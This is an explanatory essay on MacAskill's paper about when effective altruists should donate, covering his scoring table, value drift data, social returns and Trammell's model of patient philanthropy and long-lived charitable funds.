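# MacAskill's "When Should an Effective Altruist Donate?" and the debate over giving now or later

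## The question of when to give, and MacAskill's framework for answering it

A person who has decided to give money to charity must also decide when to give it. She can give now, invest the money and give a larger sum later, or borrow to give more now than she has and repay the loan from income she would otherwise have donated. Effective altruism is both the use of evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources and the movement devoted to that aim. Effective altruists debate when to give because they compare donations by cost-effectiveness, the good done per unit of money, and the same charity may be much more or less cost-effective in ten years than it is today.

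William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, set out the considerations for giving now and for giving later in *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019). He first released it as Working Paper No. 8-2019 of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and it later became the seventh chapter of Soskis and Madoff's *Giving in Time* (Rowman & Littlefield, 2023), a collection on timing in philanthropy. His chapter in an Oxford University Press volume, *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2022), is a different essay, about whether people alive today are unusually influential.

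Most individual donors in the movement give every year, though some save to give later. Giving What We Can, which MacAskill co-founded, asks its members to pledge at least 10% of their income. In 2019 it had over 3,500 members, who had together pledged more than $1.5 billion over their lifetimes. Much of that would come from income they had not yet earned, so they could still decide when to give it.

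When MacAskill wrote, Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had potential assets of $11 billion and gave away over $200 million a year, or about 2%. Its adviser, the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), had already changed its mind once about whether to hold back. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, the project's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) compared a grant today with the "last dollar", the money the foundation will give when it is using up its capital. He imagined four ways in which that last dollar might do five times as much good as a gift today to the top charities of GiveWell, which evaluates charities in global health and development. One was that reducing the risks of advanced AI might come to need billions of dollars. He gave each possibility an independent 10% chance, so the chance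 that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The last dollar would then do 1.7 times as much expected good as a gift today (34% of five), even if it achieves nothing in every other case. Karnofsky called this view tentative and unstable, and estimated that the gap between acting fully on it and acting fully on its opposite could exceed $100 million a year.

Ten years later the foundation is speeding up its giving. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it says its main reason is that it expects much more money from Good Ventures and other donors in the coming years, and wants to fund the cheapest ways of saving lives before that money arrives. It concedes that the money may never come. Tuna regrets an earlier decision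 to wait. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford's philanthropy centre, she says her team identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but held off, partly to wait for more research, while lead went on harming children irreversibly.

MacAskill starts by observing that people react inconsistently to the three options. Nobody objects when an altruistic 18-year-old spends four years at university before trying to help anyone, although she is delaying her impact to increase it. People would think it odd for Harvard or Stanford to spend its whole endowment within a few decades, and they accept that a government should borrow to pay for social programmes sooner. Yet they see an individual donor who invests her donations as compromising with selfishness, and one who borrows to give as fanatical. MacAskill suspects that people are simply comfortable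 with whatever each kind of institution already does.

The analogies are loose, and MacAskill allows that differences between the cases may explain some of the pattern. A student can't put off her education until she is 60 and still get a career's use out of it. Unlike a donor, a government recovers part of what it spends when richer citizens pay more tax. The endowment example is a little stronger than he makes it, though. He describes both foundations and universities as spending close to a legal minimum of 5%, but American law imposes a minimum payout on private foundations and not on public charities, as Benjamin Soskis explains in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. Universities are public charities, so they hold on to their money even though no law sets a minimum payout for them.

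Two philosophers had reached the case for delay before him, and by MacAskill's account both found it surprising. One was Laura Valentini, in *On the duty to withhold global aid now to save more lives* (2011). The other was Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve – for now?*, who derived it from five assumptions:

1. Future lives count as much as present ones.
2. There will still be people whom aid can save.
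3. The real cost of saving them will fall.
4. Money can grow.
5. Delay often benefits the donor too.

The first two assumptions, with either the third or the fourth, imply that $100 will save more people later than it saves now. The fifth adds the uncomfortable implication that a donor could buy a mansion, live in it for 30 years and leave the proceeds to charity. Moller responded to the charge that only a cruel person could do this while others starve. He compared it to leaving one drowning man to save two down the road, which he said often seems permissible. He set out to explain the argument rather than vindicate it, and he defended the empirical assumptions only briefly. The third is the most open to challenge. Moller expected medicines and transport to get cheaper, whereas MacAskill guesses that the best opportunities for giving are becoming scarcer.

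### The minor considerations

MacAskill sorts the reasons for and against delay into minor and major ones. He counts five as minor. The first is that giving as one earns is usually more tax-efficient. Under Britain's Gift Aid scheme, for example, the government adds 25% to a donation, up to the amount of income tax the donor has paid over the last four years. Someone who saves until retirement and then makes one very large gift could lose part of that top-up.

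Weakness of will also seems to favour giving now. A donor who plans to give at 60 may by then prefer to keep the money, so she should discount the expected benefit of waiting by the chance that this happens.

A donor-advised fund, an account that takes an irrevocable charitable gift now and pays it out to charities later, largely addresses both worries. The donor gets her tax relief at once, and she can't take the money back, because the fund pays only registered charities. But a donor who expects to enter a higher tax bracket may still gain by waiting, since her relief will then be larger. The fund also doesn't stop her from choosing worse charities later, which MacAskill treats as a separate problem about changing values.

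A fund also does not remove the argument for borrowing, because it can lock up only the money a donor already has, while a loan lets her commit future income. If she borrows to give today, self-interest will later make her repay the bank, whereas without the loan she would have to rely on altruism to donate. MacAskill compares this to tying oneself to the mast.

Philosophers disagree about whether a donor should take her own future weakness of will into account. Suppose the best plan is to save now and donate later, but she will in fact spend the savings on herself. Possibilists hold that she should still save now, because she ought to carry out the whole plan. Actualists hold that she should choose based on what she will actually do, which makes saving pointless. MacAskill finds actualism far more plausible, and his discussion of weakness of will depends on it.

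MacAskill next considers neglectedness. Money usually does more good in areas that have received less of it, because the first donors take the best opportunities. Americans have given about 2% of national income to charity for decades, so total giving has grown as incomes have risen. By MacAskill's inflation-adjusted figures, it rose from $75 billion in 1975 to $410 billion in 2017. If that continues, the problems that charity addresses will be better funded in future, which mildly favours giving now.

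Uncertainty is also a reason to give now, because in any year a war, an asteroid or a depression could make savings close to worthless. MacAskill cites the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, which allowed for a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. At that rate, the risk over 30 years is about 3%, which is too small to cancel out ordinary investment returns.

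The last of the five considerations is self-interest, which favours delay because savings also serve as insurance. MacAskill imagines a donor who can either give steadily over her life, for a total of $100,000, or save and give $110,000 at the end of her life unless a one-in-a-hundred misfortune forces her to spend the money on herself. The expected donation from saving is 99% of $110,000, or $108,900. Saving delivers more money to charities on average as long as the chance of misfortune stays below about 9%. But people also get a "warm glow" from seeing their gifts at work, which MacAskill counts as a reason to spread donations over a lifetime. He concludes that self-interest matters only mildly either way.

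The example assumes that a dollar does as much good at the end of the donor's life as it does today, which the major considerations give reason to doubt. It also conflicts with using a donor-advised fund as the remedy for weakness of will. The donor can't withdraw money from the fund if she falls ill, so money she has bound herself to give can't also serve as her reserve.

### The scoring table

MacAskill lists the considerations he thinks matter most in a six-row table. The donor scores each row from 1 (favours giving now) to 7 (favours giving later). The row for the amount of money covers investment returns, tax, weakness of will and the risk of catastrophe. Movement growth means spending that creates more donors with similar values.

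The right-hand column applies to a hypothetical donor, a 35-year-old engineer who supports malaria charities. She feels no special tie to any generation. She expects other funders to take the best opportunities soon, and expects research to make her a better judge of charities. She thinks reflection will improve her values about as much as comfort will corrupt them. She knows of a good fundraising organisation that needs money, and she expects modest returns on her savings.

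| Consideration | 1 (give now) | Neutral | 7 (give later) | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special relationships | To people now | 4: none | To people in the future | 4 |
| Changing opportunities | Better now | 4: no change | Better later | 2 |
| Knowledge | Better now | 4: no change | Better later | 6 |
| Values | Better now | 4: no change | Better later | 4 |
| Movement growth | Gift creates many like-minded donors | 3: no effect | Gift reduces their number | 2 |
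| Amount of money to donate | Will shrink significantly | 4: no change | Will grow significantly | 5 |

Her total is 23. MacAskill treats 24 as the point of indifference. Lower totals favour giving now and higher totals favour giving later, so she should lean very slightly towards giving now.

But a donor with no reason to prefer either date also scores 23, because five rows have a neutral score of 4 while movement growth, in the working paper, has a neutral score of 3. MacAskill gives no reason for the exception, and it is probably a mistake. It matters little to donors whose totals clearly favor one date, but the engineer's result depends on how it is corrected. If the point of indifference moves to 23, she has no reason to prefer either date. If the neutral score for movement growth becomes 4 and her own scores stay the same, she should still give now.

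A larger weakness, which MacAskill acknowledges, is that every row counts equally, so the total depends on how one divides up the considerations. He points out that splitting the money row into investment, tax and weakness of will would multiply its influence. If the engineer split "knowledge" into better trials and better charity evaluators and gave each a 6, her total would rise to 29. The point of indifference for seven rows is 28, so she should now wait, even though none of her beliefs has changed.

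Adding the scores is questionable in any case, because the good a donation does is the amount of money multiplied by the good each unit does. A sum of scores can replace that multiplication only if one point means the same proportional change in every row, and the scales don't ensure this. MacAskill himself doubts that the rows are equal, and suspects that the amount of money, which gets the most attention in these discussions, matters least. He also sets no score at which a donor should borrow to give rather than just give now, although he introduces the framework as a guide to all three options.

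He therefore advises donors to use the table to think through the considerations, to choose their own weights, and not to rely heavily on the totals. He hopes that later researchers will build a quantitative model, apply it to particular causes, and extend it to donors who are open to any cause.

MacAskill concludes that four considerations matter most: whether the donor has a good opportunity to invest in movement growth, how fast money is flowing into her favoured cause, how much better she will become at picking effective programmes, and how much her values will improve. He leaves out special relationships and investment returns, though both appear in the table. A donor has reason to give now if she can fund an excellent fundraising charity in a cause that is quickly attracting money, and reason to wait if she expects to know more and judge better in ten years. Many donors will have both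 reasons, and MacAskill leaves them to decide which matters more in their own case.

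## How opportunities, knowledge, values and returns change the answer

A donor may prefer to give now because she cares more about people alive today than about people in the future. Most moral philosophers deny that when people live could by itself justify this preference. MacAskill imagines hiding a bomb in a wood, timed to go off in a hundred years and kill a child not yet born. That seems no less wrong than setting it to kill a child next week. But a donor may have special ties to some people alive now, such as the fellow citizens whose taxes pay for the services she uses.

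In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, MacAskill gives such ties some weight, although he leans towards impartiality in philanthropy. He holds that someone who is unsure which moral view is correct should weight the value each view assigns to an action by her confidence in that view, and choose the action with the highest total. Most people should have some confidence that special ties matter, and almost none that strangers matter more than friends, so the calculation favours friends. MacAskill says this doesn't affect his own decisions much, but judging by his numbers, it could. He notes that on some moral views, compatriots count a hundred times as much as distant strangers. A donor with only 10% confidence in such a view and 90% in impartiality should count compatriots about eleven times as much (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9), provided the two views measure value on the same scale.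 Still, this hardly affects timing for someone who gives to malaria charities abroad, because she has no special tie to the patients of either 2026 or 2046.

### Opportunities

As the world gets richer, people solve more of their own urgent problems, and a given sum does less for those who remain in need. MacAskill points out that the number of people in extreme poverty fell from 1.9 billion in 1990 to 1 billion in 2011, even though the world's population grew. Donors have less reason to hurry if they work on problems that are not shrinking. Real income per person in Liberia and Niger, for example, has not risen since 1980, and the number of animals raised for food in the United States rose from 1.8 billion in 1960 to 9.2 billion in 2015.

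Earlier donors also take the cheapest opportunities. Smallpox was the first disease people eradicated, and it was unusually easy. Every infected person soon showed distinctive symptoms, the virus lived only in humans, and the vaccine needed no refrigeration. The campaign cost $1.6 billion in today's money and saved between 60 and 120 million lives. MacAskill's figure of $27 per life is based on 60 million lives saved; using 120 million gives about $13. Polio and measles have proved harder and more expensive.

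New money uses up a donor's opportunities fastest when it is value-aligned, meaning that it belongs to people who share her values and general worldview. If she discovers a better cause, they will probably move to it too, so MacAskill advises her to think of her gift as part of a common pool. She should give now if the pool is about to grow a lot, and save if it is about to shrink. Coefficient Giving used similar reasoning when it decided to spend faster in 2026.

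The prospect of new technologies and organisations favours giving later. A gene drive, which spreads a genetic change through a wild population, might eradicate malaria across the mosquitoes' range for a small sum by global standards. If it proves safe and feasible, a donor who saved her money to fund it could do more good than one who spent it on bednets. A donor might also know of an excellent programme that no charity runs yet, and save until one does.

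MacAskill guesses that opportunities are getting worse overall, because many of philanthropy's greatest successes happened decades ago. Besides smallpox, he mentions Rockefeller's funding of the wheat behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. This is weak evidence because it takes decades to recognise a success of that size. The best gifts of the last ten years couldn't be on the list yet.

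Even if he is right about the trend, a donor may do better by waiting for an exception. MacAskill calls this "watch then pounce". In his example, the best option today is worth 1 per unit of money. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new option worth 2 appears. If it doesn't, the best existing option loses 20% of its value. After seven years the chance that the new option has appeared is 52%, so waiting is worth 0.52 × 2 = 1.04, slightly more than giving at once.

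This leaves out the money the donor still has if no new option turns up. She can then give it to the old option, which is worth 0.8ⁿ after n years. The chance of this is 0.9ⁿ, so the full value of waiting up to n years is 2(1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 0.72ⁿ.

| Years she is willing to wait | MacAskill's calculation | Counting the fallback gift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
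| 10 | 1.30 | 1.34 |

Under these assumptions, a donor has to wait just under five years to do as well as she would by giving immediately. If she loses patience and gives after two years, she does about 10% worse, so waiting suits only people who can stick to it. The example ignores investment returns, which would make waiting look better.

The example also assumes that the new option can absorb all her money and that no other donor fills it first. For a small donor, the first assumption is much safer than the second. If other donors fill the new option first half the time, and she then gives to the old one instead, seven years of waiting is worth less than 0.8. If those donors share her values, she should be glad they acted, but her own waiting achieved nothing. Donors with shared values need one of them to hold a reserve for surprises, and a large foundation may already be doing so.

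### Knowledge and values

An opportunity can exist for years before donors recognise it, so better knowledge is a reason to wait even if the opportunities stay the same. MacAskill points to the growth of randomised trials and the founding of charity evaluators such as GiveWell. Nearly every donor gets this information almost free, because the research continues whether or not she gives. Her information is also unlikely to get worse.

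But somebody has to pay for the learning. A donor can learn by funding research, or by funding a young charity so that it can test its programme. GiveWell, then four years old, added in *Give now or later?* (2011) that its own growth and learning depended on people giving to its recommended charities. Several early supporters gave it a large amount in 2007, in some cases planning to give nothing for the next year or two, and GiveWell judged that the same money would have mattered less a year later. It also argued that people think harder about charities when their own money is at stake. A foundation that provides much of a field's money can't wait for others to pay for the learning, as an individual can, because the knowledge it is waiting for may depend on its own grants.

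People are more suspicious of changes in their values than of changes in their knowledge. A donor would normally trust her older self to know more about which programmes work, but if she expects to become much more conservative, she might see that as wisdom or as corruption. MacAskill argues that she should defer to her future self if the new values result from good processes, such as careful reflection, discussion with peers and attention to moral arguments, but not if they result from bias, cognitive decline or a change of personality. A donor who grows rich and then concludes that the rich owe little to others should suspect self-interest. This test is hard to apply, because she will probably have arguments for her new view and sincerely believe that she reflected on it.

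Value drift is a change of the bad kind, one that she would now regard as a corruption. Its cost is easy to compare with investment returns. Suppose she saves for a year at a real return of r, and there is a chance d that her values drift so badly that the money does no good by her present standards. Each dollar saved is worth (1 + r)(1 − d) dollars given today, so she breaks even when

(1 + r)(1 − d) = 1, or d = r/(1 + r).

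If a donor earns a 5% return, a risk of about 4.8% a year that her values will drift cancels the whole gain from waiting. At a 7% return, a risk of about 6.5% does. If her giving would still do half as much good after her values drifted, as it might with money in a donor-advised fund, she can tolerate about twice the risk.

The largest body of evidence comes from people who have taken Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, measured what share recorded any donation in each year after pledging. The share was 59% in the first year and about 30% after five years. According to Giving What We Can's data, about 8,600 people took the pledge between 2013 and 2023, about 3,700 of them early enough to have five years of records.

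That is an average fall of about 13% a year, far above the break-even rate, but most of it happens early. On Whitfield's fitted curve, the share of pledgers recording donations drops by a quarter after the first year, and by the fifth year it is falling by only about 2% a year. So a new pledger has good reason to doubt that she will still be giving in five years, much more than someone who has already given for five. Long-standing donors may still have less reason for confidence than the curve suggests, since Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had previously estimated.

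These figures are only a proxy for value drift. Pledgers don't have to record their donations, and some give without doing so. To see how many, Whitfield followed up 50 people who had recorded nothing in 2023 and had ignored an earlier survey. All six who gave a figure said they had donated nothing to highly effective charities that year, and two others said they had donated but gave no amount. Whitfield's calculation implies that only about 40% of active pledgers gave to such charities in 2023. However, most of those who replied said they meant to give in future or lacked the income, and someone who stops giving because they lost their job has not necessarily changed their values.

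Ties to other people in the movement seem to make a large difference. In *More empirical data on 'value drift'* (2020), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviewed six sets of data, most of them small:

- Of 16 people who were giving about half their income, or doing something equivalent, 9 were still at that level five years later.
- Of 22 people at the 10% level, 8 were.
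- Of 69 people who attended a retreat in 2014, about 10 had dropped out six years later, including only 1 of the 24 speakers.
- About 1,500 people answered a survey of the movement in 2014. Four years later, 885 respondents said they had joined by then, which suggests that about 40% had left.

Todd himself estimated that about 10% of the most engaged people would reduce their involvement over five years, as would 40% of pledgers with few other ties to the movement. Those rates are equivalent to about 2% a year, which is below the break-even rate, and 10% a year, which is above it. Both rates depend on the movement itself surviving, and Todd noted that it had not yet been through a major scandal. It went through one in 2022 with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was among the movement's biggest donors.

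One long-standing donor in the movement estimates that their yearly risk of value drift, even with attempts to prevent it, is higher than the expected real return on shares. They have also looked back at their gifts from five to ten years earlier and never come close to wishing they had invested the money instead, despite a strong stock market. Effective altruist organisations had so little money then that each gift mattered more.

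### Financial and social returns

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has returned about 7% a year after inflation over the last century. MacAskill expects lower returns in future, because that century was unusually good and may not have included the rare disasters that investors face.

GiveWell argued in 2011 that donations also earn a return, because a person who receives help can earn more and help others. It guessed that this return exceeds the interest on savings, because donors, unlike savers, aren't paid for providing money, so more good uses for donations go unfunded. Studies that MacAskill cites put the annual return at 7% to 48% for iron roofs, 30% to 39% for unconditional cash transfers, and 15% to 30% for work on contagious diseases. If such gains kept compounding, they would exceed the returns of any index fund. GiveWell still saw no clear answer on timing, and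 its author preferred to give a set share of income every year.

MacAskill replies that the gains don't keep compounding at those rates. An investor can put all her profits back into the best investment she can find, but a donor can't control how recipients use what they earn. They spend it on many things, and the benefits spread out until they grow only as fast as the world economy, whose growth he puts at about 2.25% a year.

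Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had made the same reply earlier, in *Giving now vs. later* (2013). He argues that a donor should treat the high early return as a one-off boost. A gift that grows five percentage points faster than the economy for 15 years roughly doubles in value relative to it, and the donor can get that doubling whenever she gives. He says the boost continues only if the return, multiplied by the share of gains that recipients reinvest in the same kind of work, exceeds the economy's growth rate. If a family earns 30% on a cash grant and puts a twentieth of the gains into something equally productive, those gains grow by only 1.5% a year.

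MacAskill concludes that social returns favour neither giving now nor giving later, unless those returns are declining. This is slightly too strong, because on his own account the benefits keep growing at 2.25% a year, so those of an earlier gift have more years to grow. Christiano includes this growth in his calculation. A donor who waits a year gains a year of market returns but loses a year of economic growth, so her net gain from waiting is the difference between the two rates. She should give now if the boost she can get from a good charity is shrinking faster than that difference.

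With a 5% return, the difference is under three percentage points, and a drift risk of about 2.6% a year would cancel it. The correction applies only where benefits spread through the economy. MacAskill notes that rescuing animals from factory farms or protecting a species may have no compounding effect.

His reply also has an exception for movement growth. If a donor gives to a fundraising charity that raises more than it spends, and the money comes from people who share her values, she has in effect gained money she can count on later. Some of that money may go back into fundraising, so the gains can compound. When MacAskill wrote, Giving What We Can's lowest estimate was that each dollar it received led to $6 for its top charities, and its best guess was $100.

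The newer estimates are much lower. Whitfield's best guess is $30 per dollar for 2020–2022 and $6 for 2023–2024, with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of 90 cents for the later period. Annual costs had risen about two and a half times while pledges grew more slowly. Giving What We Can estimates $7 for 2025, based on $16 million raised and $2.3 million spent. Even so, an investor earning 5% a year would need about 40 years to turn $1 into $7, though much of the money raised will also take decades to arrive because the estimate includes future donations.

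These multipliers are all averages over everything the charity spent. A new donor needs to know what one more dollar would raise, which could be much less. A high multiplier also doesn't settle when to give by itself, since a donor could use the same multiplier in ten years if it stayed at 7. She has a reason to give sooner if the money goes back into fundraising, or if the multiplier is falling. MacAskill warned that other donors would use up the best fundraising opportunities. The drop from 30 to 6 is roughly what one would expect if he was right, although changes in method explain part of it.

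### Why MacAskill ranks money last

Over thirty years, a 7% return multiplies a donation by about 7.5, and a 5% return by 4.3. MacAskill thinks better knowledge or better values could matter far more. In his example, the American government spends about $7 million to save a life at the margin, while a bednet charity saves one for about $3,500. A donor who learns this can do 2,000 times as much good. Someone who stops valuing compatriots a hundred times as much as foreigners may come to think her money can do a hundred times as much good as she had believed.

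This compares an average gain from investing with what a discovery would be worth if it happened. MacAskill admits it is hard to know how likely such discoveries are, and he doesn't multiply that value by a probability. Suppose thirty years of waiting brings a chance p of finding a use for the money that is 100 times better, and otherwise changes nothing. The expected gain is then 1 + 99p. This matches the 7.5 from investing when p is about 6.6%, and the 4.3 when p is about 3.3%. A donor who puts the chance of such a discovery at one in ten should therefore agree with his ranking.

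It is less clear that an informed donor should expect even that chance. She can look up the price of bednets now instead of saving for thirty years first, and if she already gives to them, she has made the 2,000-fold gain. For another large gain, she would need to find an opportunity a hundred times better than bednets that nobody can identify today. It would also have to still need money when she found it, though other value-aligned donors would hear about it at around the same time.

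The gain from better values depends on which values are used to measure it. A donor who counts compatriots a hundred times as much as foreigners may think the best domestic and foreign charities are about equally good. By those values, she gains nothing if she later switches to foreign charities. The switch is a hundredfold improvement only if her new values are better, so the gain depends on MacAskill's test for telling reflection from corruption. She must also still be willing to act on what she learns. If the risk of drift is 4.8% a year, she has about a 23% chance of going thirty years without drifting.

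## The case for investing for decades or centuries

Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money for a long time, possibly centuries, to do more good later. The case for it starts with compound growth. When MacAskill ranked money last in 2019, he was thinking of saving for a few decades. He later pointed out in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that a 5% return multiplies a donation about 17,000 times over 200 years, and that a fund whose return beats economic growth by one percentage point a year would increase its share of the world economy about sevenfold in that time.

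A donor who wants to buy bednets should care about the 17,000, adjusted for any rise in the cost of saving a life. A donor who wants political influence should care about her share, because her rivals will be richer too.

### Why waiting might pay

Philip Trammell, an economist at the Global Priorities Institute, has made the most detailed case for patience. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), he argues that other people's impatience keeps returns high. Suppose investors earn 6% a year, and the cost of making someone better off by a given amount rises 4% a year because people are getting richer. Investors demand the other 2% because they prefer to benefit sooner, and to benefit themselves rather than their descendants. A donor who doesn't share those preferences can do about 2% more good for each year she waits.

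Trammell illustrates this with land. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of the land outright, so someone who buys land and sells such a lease has paid about 10% of the price to own the land after the first century. If the same discount applied again, control from year 200 onwards would cost about 1% of the price.

Trammell also gives an example deliberately unfavorable to his case. A donor can give to the world's poorest people today, or invest for 279 years and then give to ordinary investors in rich countries. Those investors would be 250 times richer than their counterparts today, but at a 4.4% return the fund would have grown 165,000-fold, and he calculates that the later gift would do slightly more good.

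That result depends on how quickly money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called η (eta). If someone's income doubles, an extra dollar does half as much good for them when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2. With η = 1, the later gift does 165,000 / 250 = 660 times as much good as the original sum would do for a rich-country investor today. With η = 2, it does only 165,000 / 250², or 2.6 times as much, which is far too little to make up for the greater need of the poorest. A return well above economic growth therefore doesn't prove that investors are impatient, since they may expect to be richer later and need the money less.

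### Trammell's model

*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) builds the kind of quantitative model of when to give that MacAskill had hoped for. In the simplest case, a single funder earns a return r and gives later benefits less weight, at a yearly discount rate δ. For a very patient donor, δ may include only the risk that a catastrophe makes the money useless. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, which is about 0.2% a year.

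She should spend so that her last dollar does equally much good in every year. This means that her spending grows at a rate of (r − δ)/η. Whatever part of the return she doesn't need for that growth she can spend, so each year she should give away this share of her fund:

r − (r − δ)/η = (δ + (η − 1)r)/η

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives the same formula, crediting the result to the economist Frank Ramsey's 1928 work and this version to Trammell. With r = 5% and δ = 0.2%, the philanthropist should spend 0.2% a year if η is 1, and 2.6% if η is 2. From a fund of $1 million, that is $2,000 or $26,000 in the first year. She should spend sooner if η is higher because the very large sums she could give later would do less good per dollar. If the price of doing good rises, r should be the return minus the rate of that rise.

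At a 5% return, a funder should pay out 5% a year only if δ is also 5%, whatever the value of η. A foundation that pays out 5% a year never grows, and acts as if it were very impatient.

Suppose a second funder supports the same cause but has more money and is less patient. His discount rate is 5%, while the first funder's is 0.2%. Both care about total spending on the cause, whoever provides it.

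1. He spreads out his spending so that, by his standards, a dollar does equally much good in every year in which he gives.
2. She discounts each year by 4.8 points less than he does. By her standards, a dollar does about 4.8% more good for every year she holds on to it, so she invests everything.
3. He expects her to fund the cause later, so he has no reason to save for that period. He spends his whole budget first.
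4. When his money runs out, she becomes the only funder and starts spending at the single-funder rate.

If both fix their plans at the start, the date of the handover follows from the single-funder formula. Let a be the share of his fund that he would spend each year if he were alone, b the share she would spend, and k the size of his fund divided by the size of hers. Total spending can't jump at the handover, because one of them would then do better by moving some money across it. So she waits

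T = ln(1 + ka/b)/a years.

With a 5% return, a is 5%, and b is 0.2% or 2.6% depending on η. The last column compares the value, by her own standards, of a dollar she gives at the handover with that of a dollar she gives at the start.

| Her share of the initial money | Years she waits, η = 1 | Years she waits, η = 2 | Good done per dollar by waiting, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 21 | 3 times |
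| 1% | 156 | 105 | 155 times |
| 0.01% | 249 | 197 | 13,000 times |

Small funders gain most from patience because they can wait longest before their own money makes further spending less valuable. Trammell (2021) finds in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* that the relative gain typically grows without limit as the patient funder's share approaches zero. The less patient funder also has an advantage, because he moves first and can spend quickly, leaving the patient funder to pay for everything afterwards. In the 2020 paper, Trammell also lets the patient funder subsidise other people's later spending, and finds that she often does best to invest everything until she can afford those subsidies.

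*Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* gives a simpler reason to wait. If a less patient funder would pay for the best projects anyway, a patient funder who pays for them first adds nothing to them, so she may as well save.

Trammell roughly estimates that a perfectly patient donor who shares a narrow cause with one equally rich but normally impatient donor should wait about fifty years. A donor who wants to raise human consumption in general is in effect sharing her cause with everyone who spends money. She would have to wait until she owned a large fraction of the world's wealth, which might take a thousand years. Even if her fund had only a 0.5% risk of failing each year, it would have less than a 1% chance of lasting that long. Trammell accepts that she would probably never reach that point, but still thinks waiting would do the most good on average.

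The model also suggests that minimum payout rules greatly harm a patient funder's goals. A 5% rule forces her to give while her partner is already spending more than she thinks wise, and it stops her fund from growing. A very small patient funder should be willing to give up nearly all her money to escape such a rule. Payout rules were under debate when Trammell wrote, because in June 2021 the American senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill to impose them on donor-advised funds.

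But the model measures those gains by the patient funder's standards. By her partner's standards, a dollar given at the handover does no more good than a dollar given at the start. In the model, a legislature that shares his impatience and has given tax relief on the money has no reason to let her wait. She can ignore his 5% discount rate if he is simply impatient, but if he knows of risks that she has overlooked, her own rate is too low.

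### Founders Pledge's analysis and its fund

Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) estimated the effect of a much shorter delay, ten years. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth, and the report concerns an imaginary member, Mary, who has $1 million and wants to do the most good over the long run. The researchers multiplied three factors: her investment returns, the chance that the money still goes to good causes at the end, and the change in how much good the best opportunities do per dollar. They estimated a 70% chance that Mary does more good by investing than by giving now. On average, they estimated that she does nine times as much good, with a 90% range from 0.1 to almost 40 times.

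Investment returns can explain only a small part of that factor of nine, since ten years at 5% adds just 63%. Most of it comes from a survey of experts, many of whom saw a meaningful chance that research would reveal opportunities more than ten times better. That is a reason to wait while a young field learns quickly, but it is little evidence for or against investing over the following century. Founders Pledge found a weaker case for investing to help people alive today, which researchers have studied for longer. The average there was 2.1, and the chance that investing does more good than giving now was 50%.

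Averages like these also depend heavily on uncertainty. In an earlier post for the same project, *The case for investing to give later*, Hoeijmakers (2020) estimated that investing multiplies a donor's impact by about 1.01 over one year and by much more than 10 over ten years. Ten years of growth at 1.01 would multiply it by only about 1.10. The ten-year average is much higher because the best cases compound and dominate the average.

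Trammell applies the same reasoning to longer periods. A certain 5% annual return multiplies money 132 times in a century, while an even chance of 0% or 10% multiplies it about 6,900 times on average. Howie Lempel, one of his interviewers, objected that each dollar might do less good in a fund that large. If the fund is its cause's only funder and η is 1, these diminishing returns cancel the whole advantage, and the certain 5% is slightly better. Trammell's argument works for a fund that stays small compared with its cause's other funders.

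Founders Pledge started its Patient Philanthropy Fund in November 2021 with $1 million, according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. The fund now holds $3,249,320, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page. The fund, a British trust, invests in a global share index and keeps its money for exceptional opportunities. Until one arises, the managers give away less than 1% a year, mainly to stay in practice. Their 2025 grant was $5,393 to METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems. That is about 0.2% of the fund, close to the rate Trammell's formula gives when η is 1.

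Once the fund reaches $10 million, its managers plan to consider a wider range of investments. It is to become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. In its third-year review, *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), Founders Pledge hoped the fund would reach $10 million within a couple of years. It still has less than a third of that. With a 5% return and no new donations, it would need about 70 years to reach $100 million. Founders Pledge acknowledged in the review that faster progress in AI had led some donors to reconsider waiting, and advised them to split their money between this fund and one that spends now.

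### Whether a fund can last

In the best-known experiment, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be invested for 200 years. According to Founders Pledge, Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million in 1990. At 5% a year, each gift would have grown to about £17 million. Trammell says Boston put its money into low-return municipal bonds, and Philadelphia spent money from its fund after about a century. He thinks Franklin may still have done more good than if he had given the money at once, though nothing spectacular.

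Trammell also told Wiblin and colleagues about a man named Holdeen, who set up a trust to run for a thousand years. After he died, his children sued, arguing among other things that the trust would take over the world, and the judge let them have the money. Family trusts have generally not lasted, while some foundations and religious institutions have survived for centuries. In response to the poor overall record, Trammell says that few of these institutions tried very hard to last, and that many of those that failed were never meant to be permanent. This is fair, but it leaves very few real attempts to learn from, and people remember the survivors most easily.

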